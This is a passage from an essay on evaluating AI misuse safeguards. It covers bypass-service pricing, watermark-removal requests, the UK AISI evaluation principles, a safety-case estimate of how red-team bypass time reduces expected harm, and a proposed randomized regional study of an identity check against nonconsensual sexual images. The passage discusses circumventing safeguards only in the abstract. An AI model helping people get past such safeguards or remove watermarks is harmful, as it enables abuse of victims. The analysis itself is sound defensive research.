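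Demand distorts prices less for some services than for others. Once a seller has a working image generator, another picture costs almost nothing to make, so extra customers needn't push up the price. If many sellers compete, the price will stay close to their costs, including the cost of getting past safeguards, but if only one or two sellers can get past them, the price will depend much more on what customers will pay. Prices therefore measure friction best when there are many sellers, but a very effective safeguard would leave only a few.

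Price comparisons also have to hold quality constant. If a picture still costs $1 but looks far more realistic, the same money buys something that can do the victim more harm. Researchers could deal with this by tracking the price of a narrow service. Hughes and colleagues noticed more forum members in 2026 asking for the removal of the watermarks that mainstream AI models add to images. The going rate for removing one watermark would be a fairly direct measure of how much it adds to the cost of misuse, but it wouldn't show how many people had stopped.

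### Estimating harm before release

Developers can't wait for crime figures before deciding whether to release a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out how they can organise the evidence they have. A developer should first state which misuse the safeguards must prevent, who might attempt it, and what assumptions it is making. It should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are good enough, and plan how to reassess them after release. Finally, it should explain why the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

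Stating the requirement first makes it harder to test whatever is convenient and call the result a success. A 95% refusal rate might satisfy a requirement to discourage casual users, but it is almost no evidence of whether the safeguard would delay a skilled team by a month. Under the principles, the developer decides how much delay is enough.

Clymer and colleagues address that question with an example safety case that converts the time a red team spends into an estimate of expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

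Suppose 100 novices a year would each spend up to 60 days on an attack. Without safeguards, each has a 3% chance of success, so the developer expects three successful attacks a year. If getting past the safeguards takes 40 of the 60 days, experts might put the chance of success at 0.5%, which lowers the expected number to one every two years. If someone then publishes a bypass that cuts the 40 days to ten, each novice has 50 days left for the attack, and the chance of success might rise to 2.4%. The developer can see that most of the protection is gone earlier than crime statistics could show it, and can respond before anyone commits an attack.

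This improves on a refusal rate because it estimates harm and compares it with the harm expected without safeguards. But the estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist and how likely they are to succeed come largely from experts' judgement, and an error in any of them changes the result. If the real number of novices is 1,000, the expected harm is ten times as high, however carefully the red team measured its 40 days.

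The calculation also covers only the harm that one developer's model adds. A novice who gives up on that model and succeeds with another counts as a success for the first developer's safeguards. That may be the right way to judge whether the developer acted responsibly, but society also needs to know whether the attack happened. For engineered viruses, where even one attack would be too many, such estimates are probably the best evidence available. Scams and image abuse happen often enough to test directly whether safeguards reduce them.

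### A study that providers could run

Sexual images made without consent would suit such a test. Victims can report the images regardless of which tool produced them, and someone who targets a classmate or colleague usually lives in the same region as the victim. Several providers could agree on one new safeguard, such as an identity check before a user can edit photographs of real people, and introduce it region by region in random order.

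With 20 regions in four groups, researchers would first record the normal level of abuse for six months, before any group had the safeguard. The first group would then get it, and another would follow every three months, so all the regions would have it within 15 months. Researchers would compare the groups that had the safeguard with those still waiting, so an event that affects every region at once, like Musk's bikini post, would largely cancel out. Companies often release features gradually anyway, and the experiment only requires that they choose the order at random. Measures against sexual images of children should apply everywhere immediately and stay outside the experiment.

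The main outcome would be reports from victims to helplines, schools, police and platforms. An independent body would combine these with the providers' records. With a victim's consent, it could compare a digital fingerprint of the reported image with fingerprints of images made with the providers' tools. X already uses such fingerprints to recognise known abusive images. Matched reports would form *A*, unmatched reports would form *B*, and the waiting regions would supply *C*. If matched reports fell from 1,000 to 600 and unmatched ones rose from 500 to 620 while the waiting regions stayed the same, the quotient would again be −0.3. This time the refuge would include open-weight models on private computers, because the study would find the images through their victims.

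Pooling the data would also show how people move between providers. If providers submitted account details in scrambled form, the independent body could tell when a phone number that failed a check on one service appeared on another the next day, without learning whose number it was. A provider acting alone cannot see this movement and might count that person as deterred.

The study would need many reports to detect a modest effect. Suppose each group of regions produces 1,500 reports in three months. Comparing one treated group with one waiting group, before and after the change, involves four such counts, so the standard error of the estimated effect is about 77 reports. A 20% fall, or 300 reports, would be easy to detect. A 10% fall would be borderline significant, and natural differences between regions would make it even harder to detect. Combining all the groups and running the study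 for longer would both help.

Reports are an imperfect measure because many victims never discover the image, and others are too ashamed or frightened to come forward. This has little effect on the comparison if the proportion who report stays the same, but publicity about a new safeguard might encourage more victims to report and so hide a real fall in abuse. The providers should therefore advertise the helplines equally in all regions from the beginning, and the researchers should run a regular anonymous survey to check whether reporting habits are changing. Edited images may also escape the fingerprint check and be wrongly counted in *B*, which would exaggerate displacement. Researchers could estimate that error by editing test images and counting how many the check missed.

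Some users in waiting regions will hear about the safeguard and stop early, and some in treated regions will disguise their location. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a rule that covered everyone. After the last group starts, no untreated region remains for comparison, so the providers would have to delay that group by another year to learn whether the benefit lasts. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that most evaluations of crime prevention have follow-up periods of less than two years. Even within one year, developers would probably release several new open-weight models, and the researchers could check whether unmatched reports rose after each release.
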